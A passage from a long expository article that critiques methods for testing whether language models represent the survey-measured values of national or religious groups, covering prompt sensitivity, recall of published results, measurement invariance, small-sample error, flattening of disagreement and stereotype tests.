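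Röttger and colleagues then had two models write opinion pieces and blog posts about the same statements. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the statements in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed with them in its own prose, and Mistral 7B did the same with 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement, so the multiple-choice format seems to have made both more inclined to agree. A tester can correct for a one-way bias by reversing half the statements, but wording also had less predictable effects. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the question asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when it asked for its "view".

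### A match that comes from not answering

Some models closely match a group's survey answers without having learned anything about the group. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models' choices depended heavily on which answer was labeled "A". To remove this effect, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. Models not trained to follow instructions then gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question.

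Suppose a model has learned nothing about two groups and answers yes to a question half the time. If 55% of one group and 90% of the other say yes, the model is 5 points away from the first and 40 points away from the second, so it appears to represent the more divided group much better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with Pew and World Values Survey questions, and it mostly held for instruction-trained models too. A religious community whose members largely agree will therefore tend to get a lower alignment score than one whose members are more divided, even if the developer has done equally good work for both.

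Answering in the middle of the scale can have a similar effect. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) asked three small models WVS questions. About 40% of a Qwen model's answers were 5 or 6 out of 10. A Llama model refused 10% of the questions when the prompt named only a country, and 30% when the prompt described the country's values in detail.

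### Replies in the models' defence

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They generated about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, reworded and translated them, and compared multiple-choice answers with free text. Large models were at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions. However, the models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia, and claims to represent a tradition usually concern controversial topics. Most questions also had only two sides, support and oppose, so the comparison could not detect a shift from "agree" to "strongly agree".

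Shifts of that kind seem to be common. *The Generation Gap* (2024) reports that eight versions of a prompt produced inconsistent answers on 56.3% of WVS questions. On 95.5% of the questions, though, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or the one next to it. Röttger and colleagues' two models also moved far across the political map but stayed in the same quarter of it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by David Rozado that models lean the same way on different political tests. So a model's general direction is often fairly stable, but an alignment score depends on its exact position, which isn't stable.

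Survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers also depend on wording, question order and the interviewer, as *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) points out. They measure the effect by giving different versions of a survey to different halves of a sample. But models also react to changes that people mostly ignore. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models with changes that should not have mattered, such as scrambling the letters inside a word, and all nine shifted their answers.

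Stronger models have reduced some of this instability. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the answers of 340 Americans to two questions about vaccines, ten times each. Agreement across the repeated runs was at least 0.97 out of 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but as low as 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini. The way a question is presented still affects the answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reversed the order of the options in WVS questions, which changed 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 22.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. On American survey questions, repeating an identical prompt changed only 1% to 3% of answers.

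Consistent answers can still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was very consistent in Huang and Lee's test, but it predicted that 34% of the respondents would deny that vaccines are safe, when 4% did. Huang and Lee also found that a formal, survey-style prompt improved one measure of how well Claude's predictions matched individuals' confidence in federal oversight of vaccines, but worsened the match with the overall spread of answers. Choosing a prompt by its score on one measure may therefore worsen the result on the other.

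This instability is a reason to test many wordings and orders, and to choose them before seeing the results, as Khan and colleagues recommend. The fine-tuned model and its comparison models should all get the same versions. If a model tuned on Polish Catholic newsletters scores 2 points higher on average than one tuned on Lutheran newsletters, but scores lower on four wordings out of ten, the average lead is weak evidence that the model learned anything specifically Catholic. The developer also cannot assume that a check on the base model still holds after training, since *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) suggests that the influence of earlier answers on later ones differs between models and between releases.

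### From some questions to others, and from one country to another

Khan and colleagues also tested whether results on a few issues predict results on the rest. They had the models answer a 24-question survey as residents of 65 countries. The survey scores six dimensions devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. The researchers grouped the countries by all six scores, then by every smaller combination of them. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full ones barely better than chance.

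Real people's scores gave much the same result, so it has more to do with cultures than with any defect in the models. It still limits the claims a test can support. A developer who has compared a model with Moroccans only on religion has little basis for claiming that it represents Moroccan attitudes to work.

In a third test, the models were prompted to answer as people from each of 15 countries. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. The ratio fell to 1.94 with prompts from a program that searched for better ones using half of the questions and the human answers to them.

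The first figure is hard to accept as a measure of opinion. If 0.114 is roughly the typical difference between two countries, a ratio of 6.14 puts the models about 0.7 from people on a scale from 0 to 1. Random answers would be only about 0.4 away. A reversed scale or unusable answers may have contributed. The 1.94 is more plausible, though part of it probably comes from comparing single answers with averages. By either figure, Germans' answers would be a better guide to French opinion than these models were. Khan and colleagues say that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and that steering may work in narrower cases.

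### Recalling published results

A model may also match a survey because its training data included the results. The WVS publishes its figures by country and question, and many papers and news reports repeat them. From this text, a model could learn what share of Egyptians call religion very important and produce that figure when a tester asks for Egyptian answers. But it might still give religion no weight when an Egyptian user asks whether to take a job that requires working through Friday prayers.

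Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, found a probable case of recall in a different survey. They asked 16 models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer, and expressed each model's accuracy as a number of human respondents:

r = V / G

G is the model's average squared error, and V is the average error from using one randomly chosen person's answer as the estimate. A model "worth" 20 respondents is as accurate, on average, as a poll of 20 people. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and much-cited American survey, but only 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes. If the model had memorised General Social Survey results, that would explain the difference.

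On GlobalOpinionQA, which contains WVS questions, the best model was worth 17 respondents at most, so there is no comparable sign of recall there.

Bang and colleagues also used 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after all the models had been trained. On these, the models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents and ranked in almost the same order as before. Evidently they can predict much of public opinion without having seen the results. But most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models did better anyway.

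A developer can run the same kind of test for a particular group by asking its members new questions and keeping the answers unpublished. They can also use the new wave of the WVS if they finish the model before the organisers release the data. New questions may be harder, so the prompted baseline has to answer both the published and the unpublished questions. Suppose the fine-tuned model scores 90 on published questions and 78 on unpublished ones, and the baseline scores 80 and 77. Fine-tuning has then added 10 points on the published questions, whose answers may have been in the training data, but only 1 point on the unpublished ones.

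Recalling survey results is harmless if the model is only meant to report public opinion, but it undermines the claim that training on the group's texts taught the model the group's values.

### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

Even a steady model with no access to the results can only be as good a match for people's values as the survey is a measure of them. Researchers who compare countries need measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The WVS question "How important is God in your life?", answered from 1 to 10, shows what can go wrong. Suppose a researcher uses it to measure how religious people are:

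answer = a + b × religiosity + error

The starting point a and the slope b describe how people in a given country turn their religiosity into an answer. Suppose people in two countries are equally religious, at 4 on an underlying scale, and a is 1 in both. In the first country, most believers worship a single God, b is 1.5, and the average answer is 7. In the second, many people honour ancestors and local deities and find the question a poor fit, b is only 0.5, and the average answer is 3. Equal slopes let researchers compare how religiosity relates to other things, such as family size, but comparing averages also requires equal starting points.

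Part of the wide gap between the American and Chinese averages on this question could have such a cause. A model that gives the Chinese average matches what Chinese respondents told the interviewers, whether or not invariance holds. But concluding that the model has learned how religious Chinese people are requires invariance. It also requires invariance between people and the model, and the unusual correlations Libovický found are a reason to doubt that an answer indicates the same wider set of views in both.

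In *Comparative Political Studies*, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) tested whether the value scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from the WVS meet this condition. They concluded that the scales are comparable only among a small number of rich democracies. Welzel and Inglehart replied in the same journal that scales should instead be judged by whether countries' scores predict what theory says they should, such as how democratic a country is, and that their scales pass this test. They argued that the items in a scale need not correlate within every country, just as income and schooling can both count towards social status without rising together everywhere.

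Welzel and other colleagues, including Inglehart, added in 2021 that when almost everyone answers at one end of a scale, little variation is left, so the items can correlate only weakly even if they measure the same thing. Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied that statistical methods for ordered categories deal with this problem. They also argued that checking a scale against outside facts already assumes that its scores are comparable. For example, if people in rich countries are more willing to tell an interviewer that they approve of divorce, scores will rise with wealth and democracy even where private opinions are the same. Welzel and his colleagues replied again, and the dispute remains open.

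Welzel and Inglehart's defence is reasonable for their purpose of explaining differences between countries. It helps a model's developer much less, because predicting how democratic Poland is doesn't show that the scale measures what individual Poles value. Researchers who test models have mostly said little about the dispute. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), for instance, uses the survey as its "ground truth" and mentions Alemán and Woods in a single clause. It is safer to compare the model with one group at a time, question by question, without using the country map.

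### A nation's sample and a tradition's members

Country surveys sample national populations, which rarely match the membership of a single tradition. In Poland, where most people are Catholic, a match with the national sample can't show whether a model has learned Catholic views or Polish ones. Surveys also cover diasporas poorly. Sikhs in Canada aren't in the Indian sample, and only a handful will be in the Canadian one. The WVS translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Members of smaller language groups may therefore have to answer in a second language, and those who can't may be missing from the sample.

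A developer can pick out a minority's members from the national data, but few will be there. *ACE-Align* (2026) lists 1,692 usable respondents for India in wave 7. If they matched the census of 2011, about 240 would be Muslims, 39 Christians and 6 Jains. The margin of error on a percentage shows what that does to a comparison. For a simple random sample, 95% of results fall within

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

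of the true share p, where n is the number of respondents. If half the group holds a view, the margin is 2.5 points with 1,500 respondents and 12.7 points with 60. The sample is 25 times smaller, so the error is five times larger. A model that said 60% when the truth was 50% would look clearly wrong against the large sample, but could easily pass as accurate against the small one.

Members of a minority often live close together, which widens the margin of error further. Interviewers usually visit clusters of households, and neighbours tend to hold similar views. Suppose the 60 respondents come from six villages, ten from each, and the correlation between neighbours' answers is 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The 60 respondents provide as much information as about 32 independent ones, and the margin widens to 17 points. A developer would need about 385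 independent respondents to reduce it to 5 points, which usually means commissioning a survey of the group.

A second model can't stand in for missing survey respondents, because it may make the same errors as the first. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the two best models were much closer to each other than to the human answers. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

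### The same faults in other benchmarks

Using a nation to stand for a culture is one of six recurring faults that AlKhamissi and colleagues identify in their review of 20 benchmarks. Their table, which actually has 21 rows, marks the faults as follows:

| Fault | Benchmarks marked |
|---|---|
| Material from online platforms whose users are mostly Western and urban | 20 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
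| Survey scales replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Nations stand for cultures | 6 |
| The designers assume consensus | 6 |
| Questions lack their social or historical context | 4 |

These counts are rough, and the one for nations is probably too low because it leaves out NormAd, which sorts rules of etiquette by country. One entry, CoCo-LM, is a training method, not a benchmark. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the benchmarks by hand and don't claim the sample is representative. Still, developers use these well-known tests to support claims of cultural competence, and all but one of them have the first fault.

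Some critics would give up fixed measures of culture. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, argues that defining culture through a fixed dataset risks stereotyping people, and that evaluators should ask "when is culture?" before asking what it is. That question is useful because a Moroccan may answer differently as a parent, a voter and a guest. But a developer who says that a model represents Moroccans has made a fixed claim, and nobody could show it to be false without some fixed measure. AlKhamissi and colleagues make the more practical proposal of keeping nationality as one layer alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties.

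### What a good result establishes

Suppose a developer surveys 400 Polish Catholics with 60 new questions, and a fine-tuned model reproduces the spread of their answers across ten wordings better than the prompted baseline. This is good evidence that the model represents the group in one of the four senses, by giving the members' views in about the right proportions. The evidence covers that group, the topics in the questionnaire and the time of the interviews. It doesn't show that the model can give the members' reasons, or that it would advise anyone accordingly.

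A close match with survey results also doesn't show that the model can tell how a particular Catholic would answer. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the probability of each answer to WVS questions, given a person's country, age, sex, education and type of settlement. The model's spread of answers was close to the human one, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.037. Yet the answer it rated most likely was the person's real answer only 28% of the time. A simple table of the most common answers among similar people was right 39% of the time. Anyone with the survey data can build that table, so a model is mainly useful for questions the group hasn't been asked. Nobody can check its answers to those questions against a published survey.

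## Detecting stereotypes and lost disagreement

In Chen and colleagues' test, a table of the most common answers predicted individuals' answers better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, although such a table contains no disagreement. A fine-tuned model can score well in the same way, by giving every member of a group the group's typical answer. The result is flattening, the loss of real differences of opinion within or between groups.

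### Higher alignment, fewer different answers

Zhang and colleagues measured alignment and flattening in the same six models. They used 31 WVS questions, on subjects such as trust, immigration and government, and 80 respondents from each of 14 countries. The models answered as each respondent, given a description that included country, sex, age, class and education. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 20 people's answers per country to the same questions and tested it on other people.

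Both of their scores come from one formula, which they call soft accuracy. For answers a and b to a question with k ordered options,

soft accuracy = 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1)

If the options have no order, soft accuracy is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they differ. Alignment is the average soft accuracy between the model's answer for a persona and the real person's answer. Diversity is 1 minus the average soft accuracy between the model's answers for two personas from different countries. Both are multiplied by 100.

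Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, while diversity collapsed:

| Model | Diversity, before → after | Options used per question, before → after | Matches the most common human answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.5 → 1.1 | 41% → 48% |
| Llama-3 | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.1 → 1.5 | 41% → 58% |
| Llama-3.1 | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.3 → 1.7 | 42% → 57% |
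| Qwen2.5 | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.7 → 1.1 | 41% → 56% |
| Qwen3 | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.4 → 1.4 | 39% → 52% |
| Mistral | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.6 → 1.2 | 40% → 55% |
| People | 37.9 | 3.6 | 50% |

A second version of each model, trained without the American and Australian answers, also stayed below 11.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on the majority's view. The table is better evidence that the models settled on one answer per question than that they settled on the majority's. After training, Gemma used barely more than one option per question, yet it matched the most common human answer less than half the time. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people said "somewhat". Nearly all the fine-tuned models always said "not very much", which 27% of people chose. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a cautious choice close to most people's answers. But by the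 paper's formula and percentages, always saying "somewhat" would have scored 0.79, compared with 0.74 for always saying "not very much".

The diversity score also doesn't measure disagreement within a country, because it compares only personas from different countries. A model could score very high on diversity while giving all Nigerian personas one answer and all Russian personas another.

### How the score rewards a single answer

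The polarised question from the discussion of survey measures shows why flattened models look good. People split 40, 10, 10 and 40 per cent across its four answers. A model that always answers "agree" is exactly right for 10% of people, one step off for 50% and two steps off for 40%, so its expected soft accuracy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × ⅔ + 0.4 × ⅓, or about 0.57.

| What the model does | Expected soft accuracy |
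|---|---|
| Always answers "agree" | 0.57 |
| Draws its answers from the human distribution | 0.51 |
| Always answers "strongly agree" | 0.50 |

A model that reproduces the population perfectly therefore scores lower than one that always gives an answer only a tenth of people hold. This can also happen on questions that aren't polarised. If a model draws its answers at random, its expected score is the average of the scores for always giving each answer, weighted by how often the model gives it. An average can't exceed its largest member, so there is always some single answer that would score at least as well if given every time. On the trust question, even always answering "not very much", which is a poor choice, scores higher (0.74) than perfect sampling (0.73).

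The paper gives the human reference for alignment as 100, which is each person's agreement with themselves. Its diversity figure provides a more realistic reference. If people from different countries differ by 37.9 on average, a randomly chosen foreigner would score 62.1 on alignment with a given respondent. A compatriot of the same age and class would presumably score somewhat higher. The versions of Llama-3 and Mistral trained without American and Australian answers scored 68.0 and 69.9, so a model that faithfully reproduced people's disagreements could easily have scored lower than these two.

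The scoring rule doesn't explain why the models flattened, because they were trained to reduce the loss instead, and flattening raises the loss sharply. On the polarised question, a model that matches the human share for each option has an average loss of 1.19, compared with 4.15 for one that gives "agree" 97% and each other option 1%.

### Why fine-tuned models flatten

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is a low-rank bias, a tendency of neural networks to settle on solutions that use few independent dimensions. This is different from the rank a developer sets in LoRA. On their account, earlier training leaves fine-tuning too few dimensions to represent the less prominent cultural distinctions. As evidence, they listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question and pooled the lists. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons on a model's original list remained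 after fine-tuning, and the number of new neurons was less than half the length of the original list.

They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous causal test. A model that has come to give everyone nearly the same answer might well use fewer neurons, whatever made its answers so similar.

A simpler explanation is that the answers were generated with greedy decoding. A model that had learned exactly how Moroccans divide on a question would still give every Moroccan persona the most common answer, and the disagreement would show only in its probabilities. Greedy decoding can't be the whole explanation, because the untuned models also used it and gave more varied answers. But some of that variety may have been mistaken reactions to details of the persona, which training on real answers should remove.

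Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, provide evidence against a built-in limit. They measured the chance that two answers to the same prompt coincide:

C = Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of answers that go to option k. Dividing the model's C by the human one gives 1 if the two are equally varied and 2 if the model has half as many effective choices. For three of the four models they tested, the typical ratio before training was between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough training data from the WVS and two American surveys, all four came close to 1. They used LoRA, so even a deliberately low-rank change left room for human levels of disagreement.

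They also proved a limit on how far wrong the variety can be:

|C of people − C of model| ≤ √KL

KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is how far the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. As training brings the loss down to that minimum, the model's variety must approach the correct amount. This limit on the error in C is fairly loose, since a KL of only 0.01 still allows C to be off by 0.1. The right amount of variety also doesn't guarantee the right opinions, because a population split 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent has the same C as one split 40, 10, 10 and 40 percent.

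*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) directly tested the effect of greedy decoding. Using six WVS questions in 12 countries, Ziaei compared the standard deviation of the model's answers with that of people's answers. After survey training, the most accurate model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, gave the respondent's real answer 57.9% of the time, and its answers had half the standard deviation of people's. Always giving the most common answer to each question was right 52.6% of the time. Giving the most common answer in each country was right 63.2% of the time, although those answers have no spread within a country.

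If the model's probabilities had still contained the disagreement, sampling should have recovered it. But sampling changed only 3.7% of the answers and raised the share of spread retained from 0.50 to 0.51, so this model had lost the disagreement. However, its survey training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other rather than to match a distribution. Skobelev and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, which may explain why their results were the opposite.

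Much of the flattening also happened before any survey training. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, cut the spread from 1.22 times the human level to 0.59 times. Of the models Ziaei tested, the raw model was closest to people by Wasserstein distance, although several others were more accurate about individuals.

Developers can also train a model on the whole distribution of a group's survey answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) and *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) both train a model to give each answer option a probability that matches the percentage of the group who chose it. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that its own trained method recovers the spread of WVS answers,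 while several other methods concentrate probability on a few options, but it illustrates this with only two questions.

Asking the model what percentage of a group would give each answer requires no training, but *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that models asked this way overestimated disagreement among people who share an ideology, especially among liberals.

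### Answers pulled towards the group's centre

Flattening also occurs in models not trained on survey data. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven general models answer 55 WVS questions for 1,000 real respondents, first with no information about the person and then with a profile covering age, education, occupation, continent, class and immigration status. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's. Adding the profile improved accuracy for five models, including Llama-3.1-70B (from 0.336 to 0.605) and GPT-5.1 (from 0.584 to 0.613).

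To test whether the models preserved individuality, the researchers grouped the respondents by one attribute at a time and defined each group's centre as the median human answer to each question. The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the group's centre than their own answers are. It was 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B and 80.8% for GPT-5.1. When the researchers replaced the model's answers with another random member's, the rate was about 50%, as expected, because either member is equally likely to be closer to the centre.

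A model that gave everyone middling answers would also have a high rate, however people were grouped. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate. For five of the seven models, the rate was significantly higher with the real groups than with the shuffled ones on all six attributes.

That shows that the groups matter, but not how much. Qwen2.5-72B's rate averaged 5.36 standard deviations above the rates for shuffled groups. If one standard deviation is about 1.2 points, the ordinary sampling error for 1,000 people, the real groups added only about 6 points. Most of the 33 points above the human baseline would then have appeared with arbitrary groups too.

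A more basic objection is that a model can have a high homogenisation rate and still have an accurate picture of the group. Suppose a forecaster knows only that someone is a 57-year-old clerk with a secondary education. The guess with the smallest expected error, counted in steps along the scale, is the median answer of such people. A forecaster who always guessed the median would have a homogenisation rate of nearly 100%, even with a perfectly accurate picture of the group. A high rate therefore shows only that the model lacks information about the individual or doesn't use it.

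Zhong and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from 0.599 to 0.550 when it had the profile, while its homogenisation rate was 69.4%. So this model's answers, at least, weren't moving to the centre because that made them more accurate. They also tried giving GPT-5.1 statements drawn from the person's own survey answers, such as that the person strongly values family. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, when it should have fallen if missing information were the only problem. This was a small test with one model, and knowing that someone values family does little to distinguish them from other people.

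A secondary measure in the paper gives better evidence of a false picture. It divides the distance between groups in the model's answers by the distance between the same groups of people. The careful forecaster would score about 1. QwQ-32B scored 1.77 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.46, so they exaggerated how much groups differ. GPT-5.1 had one of the highest homogenisation rates but scored 0.95, so the groups in its answers were about as far apart as the real groups, as we would expect if the objection is right.

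A low rate isn't necessarily a good sign either. When the models received a conversation with the user instead of the profile, GPT-5.1's rate dropped to 32.4%, and the paper presents conversation as better at preserving individuality. But another model had written these conversations from the same kind of profile, so they contained nothing about the real person's opinions. GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. Its answers had moved away from the centre without getting closer to the person's own, which would also happen if it answered at random.

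The objection holds for a model that makes one best guess about one person. But if a developer claims that a model reproduces the spread of members' views, the model should give different answers when a tester samples the same profile many times.

### Group differences that are too large or too small

Chen and colleagues argue that models caricature groups rather than flatten them. In an American survey, political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models. On the WVS, country also determined the models' answers far more than it did people's.

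*Necessary for What?* (2026) seems to find the opposite. In the typical model, differences between groups were about a fifth as large as in the human data. On one question where Black and White Americans were 17 points apart, the gap was 5 points or less in seven of eleven models.

Both findings can be true of the same model. Take two groups of equal size answering a ten-point question:

| | Average, group A | Average, group B | Standard deviation within each group | Variation explained by group |
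|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 4% |
| Model | 5.2 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 36% |

The model shrinks the gap between the groups by 40%, but group membership explains nine times as much of the variation because almost all the disagreement within the groups disappears. Group membership can therefore explain a high share of the variation even when the differences between groups are too small, so a tester needs to look at the gap itself.

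Where researchers have done that, the result depends on the kind of group. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was too wide and the spread within each party too narrow, in one case under half the human level. GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and largest of its three models, was the most extreme. In *Necessary for What?*, the models missed a difference between racial groups, reversed one between religious groups, and overstated one between income groups. The reversal is the most worrying error for anyone modelling a religious tradition, and a test on party politics wouldn't reveal it.

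### Caricature in written answers

Multiple-choice answers can't show whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it writes freely, such as a model meant to represent Catholics mentioning the Pope when asked about mortgages. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced an early test that checks written answers first for distinctiveness and then for exaggeration.

They had GPT-4 write 100 forum comments for each combination of persona and topic. They also collected comments by "a person" on the same topic, and comments by the persona on no particular topic. First, a program tried to tell the persona's comments from those of "a person". If it couldn't, there was no caricature. Next, they drew a line between words typical of the topic and words typical of the persona, and measured where the comments fell on it:

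exaggeration = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Here s is the average position of the persona's comments on the topic, s₀ is that of the comments by "a person", and s₁ is that of the persona's comments when it is given no topic. A score near 1 means that the persona's comments on a topic such as health are much like the comments it makes about itself when given no topic.

Caricature scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad, uncontroversial topics. Scores fell when topics were more specific, so a tester who asks only specific questions could miss caricature. Scores for women were low, but the comments generated for female personas without a topic included one praising a new vacuum cleaner. The measure can therefore miss stereotypes, so a model needs separate checks for stereotypes and caricature.

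The test uses no human writing, so it can establish only a limited amount about a community. Real Catholics probably do mention their faith when they discuss euthanasia. To judge a model tuned on parish newsletters, a developer would have to place parishioners' own comments on the same line and check whether the model's comments fall closer to the persona end.

### Portraits by outsiders

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared models with human writing. They reasoned that online text seldom states who wrote it, so text that names a group may well be written by an outsider. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore have learned mostly from what sighted people write about blindness.

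One study recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models then answered in the same roles, 100 times each. When asked what it is like to be White, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it first said it regretted that it couldn't fully see the crowds at the border.

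The effect did not appear for every group, and it disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. Names that suggested a Black man or woman often brought the answers closer to those of group members than the plain label did.

The models were also less varied than people on nearly every measure. Raising the temperature, which makes less probable words more likely, didn't fix this. GPT-4's sentences became incoherent before the opinions they expressed were as varied as people's.

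Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the training loss, which they think favours the most likely answer. This part of their argument is weak because, as the polarised question showed, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people give each answer. Their argument about outsiders is stronger, and it is a reason for community fine-tuning, since a corpus of members' own posts provides the missing link between text and author. They make no claim about models trained that way, but a developer can reuse their design by asking some Polish Catholics to answer questions and some non-religious Poles to answer as they think Catholics would, then checking which group's answers the tuned model's are closer to.

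### A more traditional Japan

A stereotype can also be out of date. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three leading models ten personal dilemmas from users in ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist the advice was, from 1 to 5. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the WVS answers he matched to each dilemma. Only the advice for Japan was less individualist, by 0.43 points. He concludes that the models learned an outdated picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

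That is plausible, but the survey side of the comparison is unsound. The paper uses item Q45 for attitudes to divorce and Q75 for gender roles, but the survey's catalogue lists Q45 as a question about greater respect for authority (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2024) and Q75 as one about confidence in universities (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2023). The benchmark for an unhappy marriage therefore measures attitudes to authority.

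The scaling also puts Japan's survey value at the maximum, 5.00, on four of the ten dilemmas, so advice to Japanese users could only match it or fall below it. The advice for Japan had an average rating of 3.68, almost the same as for Mexico (3.69) and China (3.65), so Japan stands out in this study mostly because of the survey values the advice was compared with.

One result doesn't depend on the survey values. With the question in Japanese, the advice scored 3.90, and adding "I am from Japan" lowered the score to 3.63. Naming the country apparently made the advice more group-minded, though the raters also knew the country, which may have affected how they scored the advice. To show that the models' picture of Japan is outdated, a tester would have to ask the models and Japanese people the same questions, and preferably also compare the models' answers with older Japanese surveys.

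### Three measures to report together

A developer who claims to represent members' views should report at least three things beside the alignment score, all computed from sampled answers.

The spread within the group is the standard deviation of the model's answers to each question, divided by the standard deviation of members' answers. The distance between groups is the difference between the model's average answers for two groups, reported next to the human difference. Both differences keep their signs so that a reversal is visible. C-DIST can't measure this distance because identical adapters get a perfect score. Minority positions retained compares the model's share with the members' share for each answer that a sizeable minority of members give.

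Pew's figures on contraception, 72% in favour among weekly Mass-goers and 90% among other US Catholics, show how the measures work together. Suppose again that everyone else said no, and that 30% attend weekly:

| Model | Yes, weekly | Yes, others | Agreement with individuals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer | 100% | 100% | 85% | No spread, no gap, no dissenters |
| Faithful | 72% | 90% | 75% | Nothing |
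| One Catholic public | 85% | 85% | 74% | No gap |
| Caricature | 0% | 100% | 71% | Gap of 100 points, no spread |

Agreement with individuals again ranks the typical answer first, and it barely separates the faithful model from the one that ignores Mass attendance. The gap between weekly attenders and the rest clearly separates them, since it should be 18 points and is zero in the model that ignores attendance. The standard deviation would not, because that model's 85% in both groups makes it slightly too small for weekly attenders and slightly too large for the rest, so it is about right on average.

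A model can also match the spread of a community's answers while missing a minority view. If 5% of a community answer 10 on a ten-point question and everybody else answers 3, the average is 3.35 and the standard deviation is 1.53. A model that answers 2 half the time and 5 half the time comes close on both, with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, but it never gives the minority's answer.

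Averages across groups can also hide such losses. The Tulu model that kept half of the human spread overall kept 70% to 87% of it in the Western countries Ziaei tested, but only 11% in Nigeria. Zhang and colleagues looked at the Nigerian personas their models matched worst. Fine-tuning on all 14 countries moved three models closer to these personas and three further away, with Qwen2.5's score falling from 51.5 to 37.6. Leaving the American and Australian answers out of the training data moved all six further away, which counts against the idea that Western answers were crowding out the Nigerian ones.

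The size of the human sample limits how small a minority view a developer can check. If 5% of 400 surveyed Polish Catholics hold a view, that is about 20 people, and the margin of error is roughly 2 percentage points either way. A model that expresses the view 1% of the time has clearly lost most of it, but one that expresses it 4% of the time may have lost nothing, because 4% is within the margin of error.

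## Testing advice and reactions in concrete situations

A model could reproduce a group's survey answers, including the minority answers, and still give the group's members bad advice. Surveys mostly cover what people value in general, but someone who consults a chatbot usually has a particular problem in which values conflict and they may prefer to hear one answer over another.

### Stated values and chosen actions

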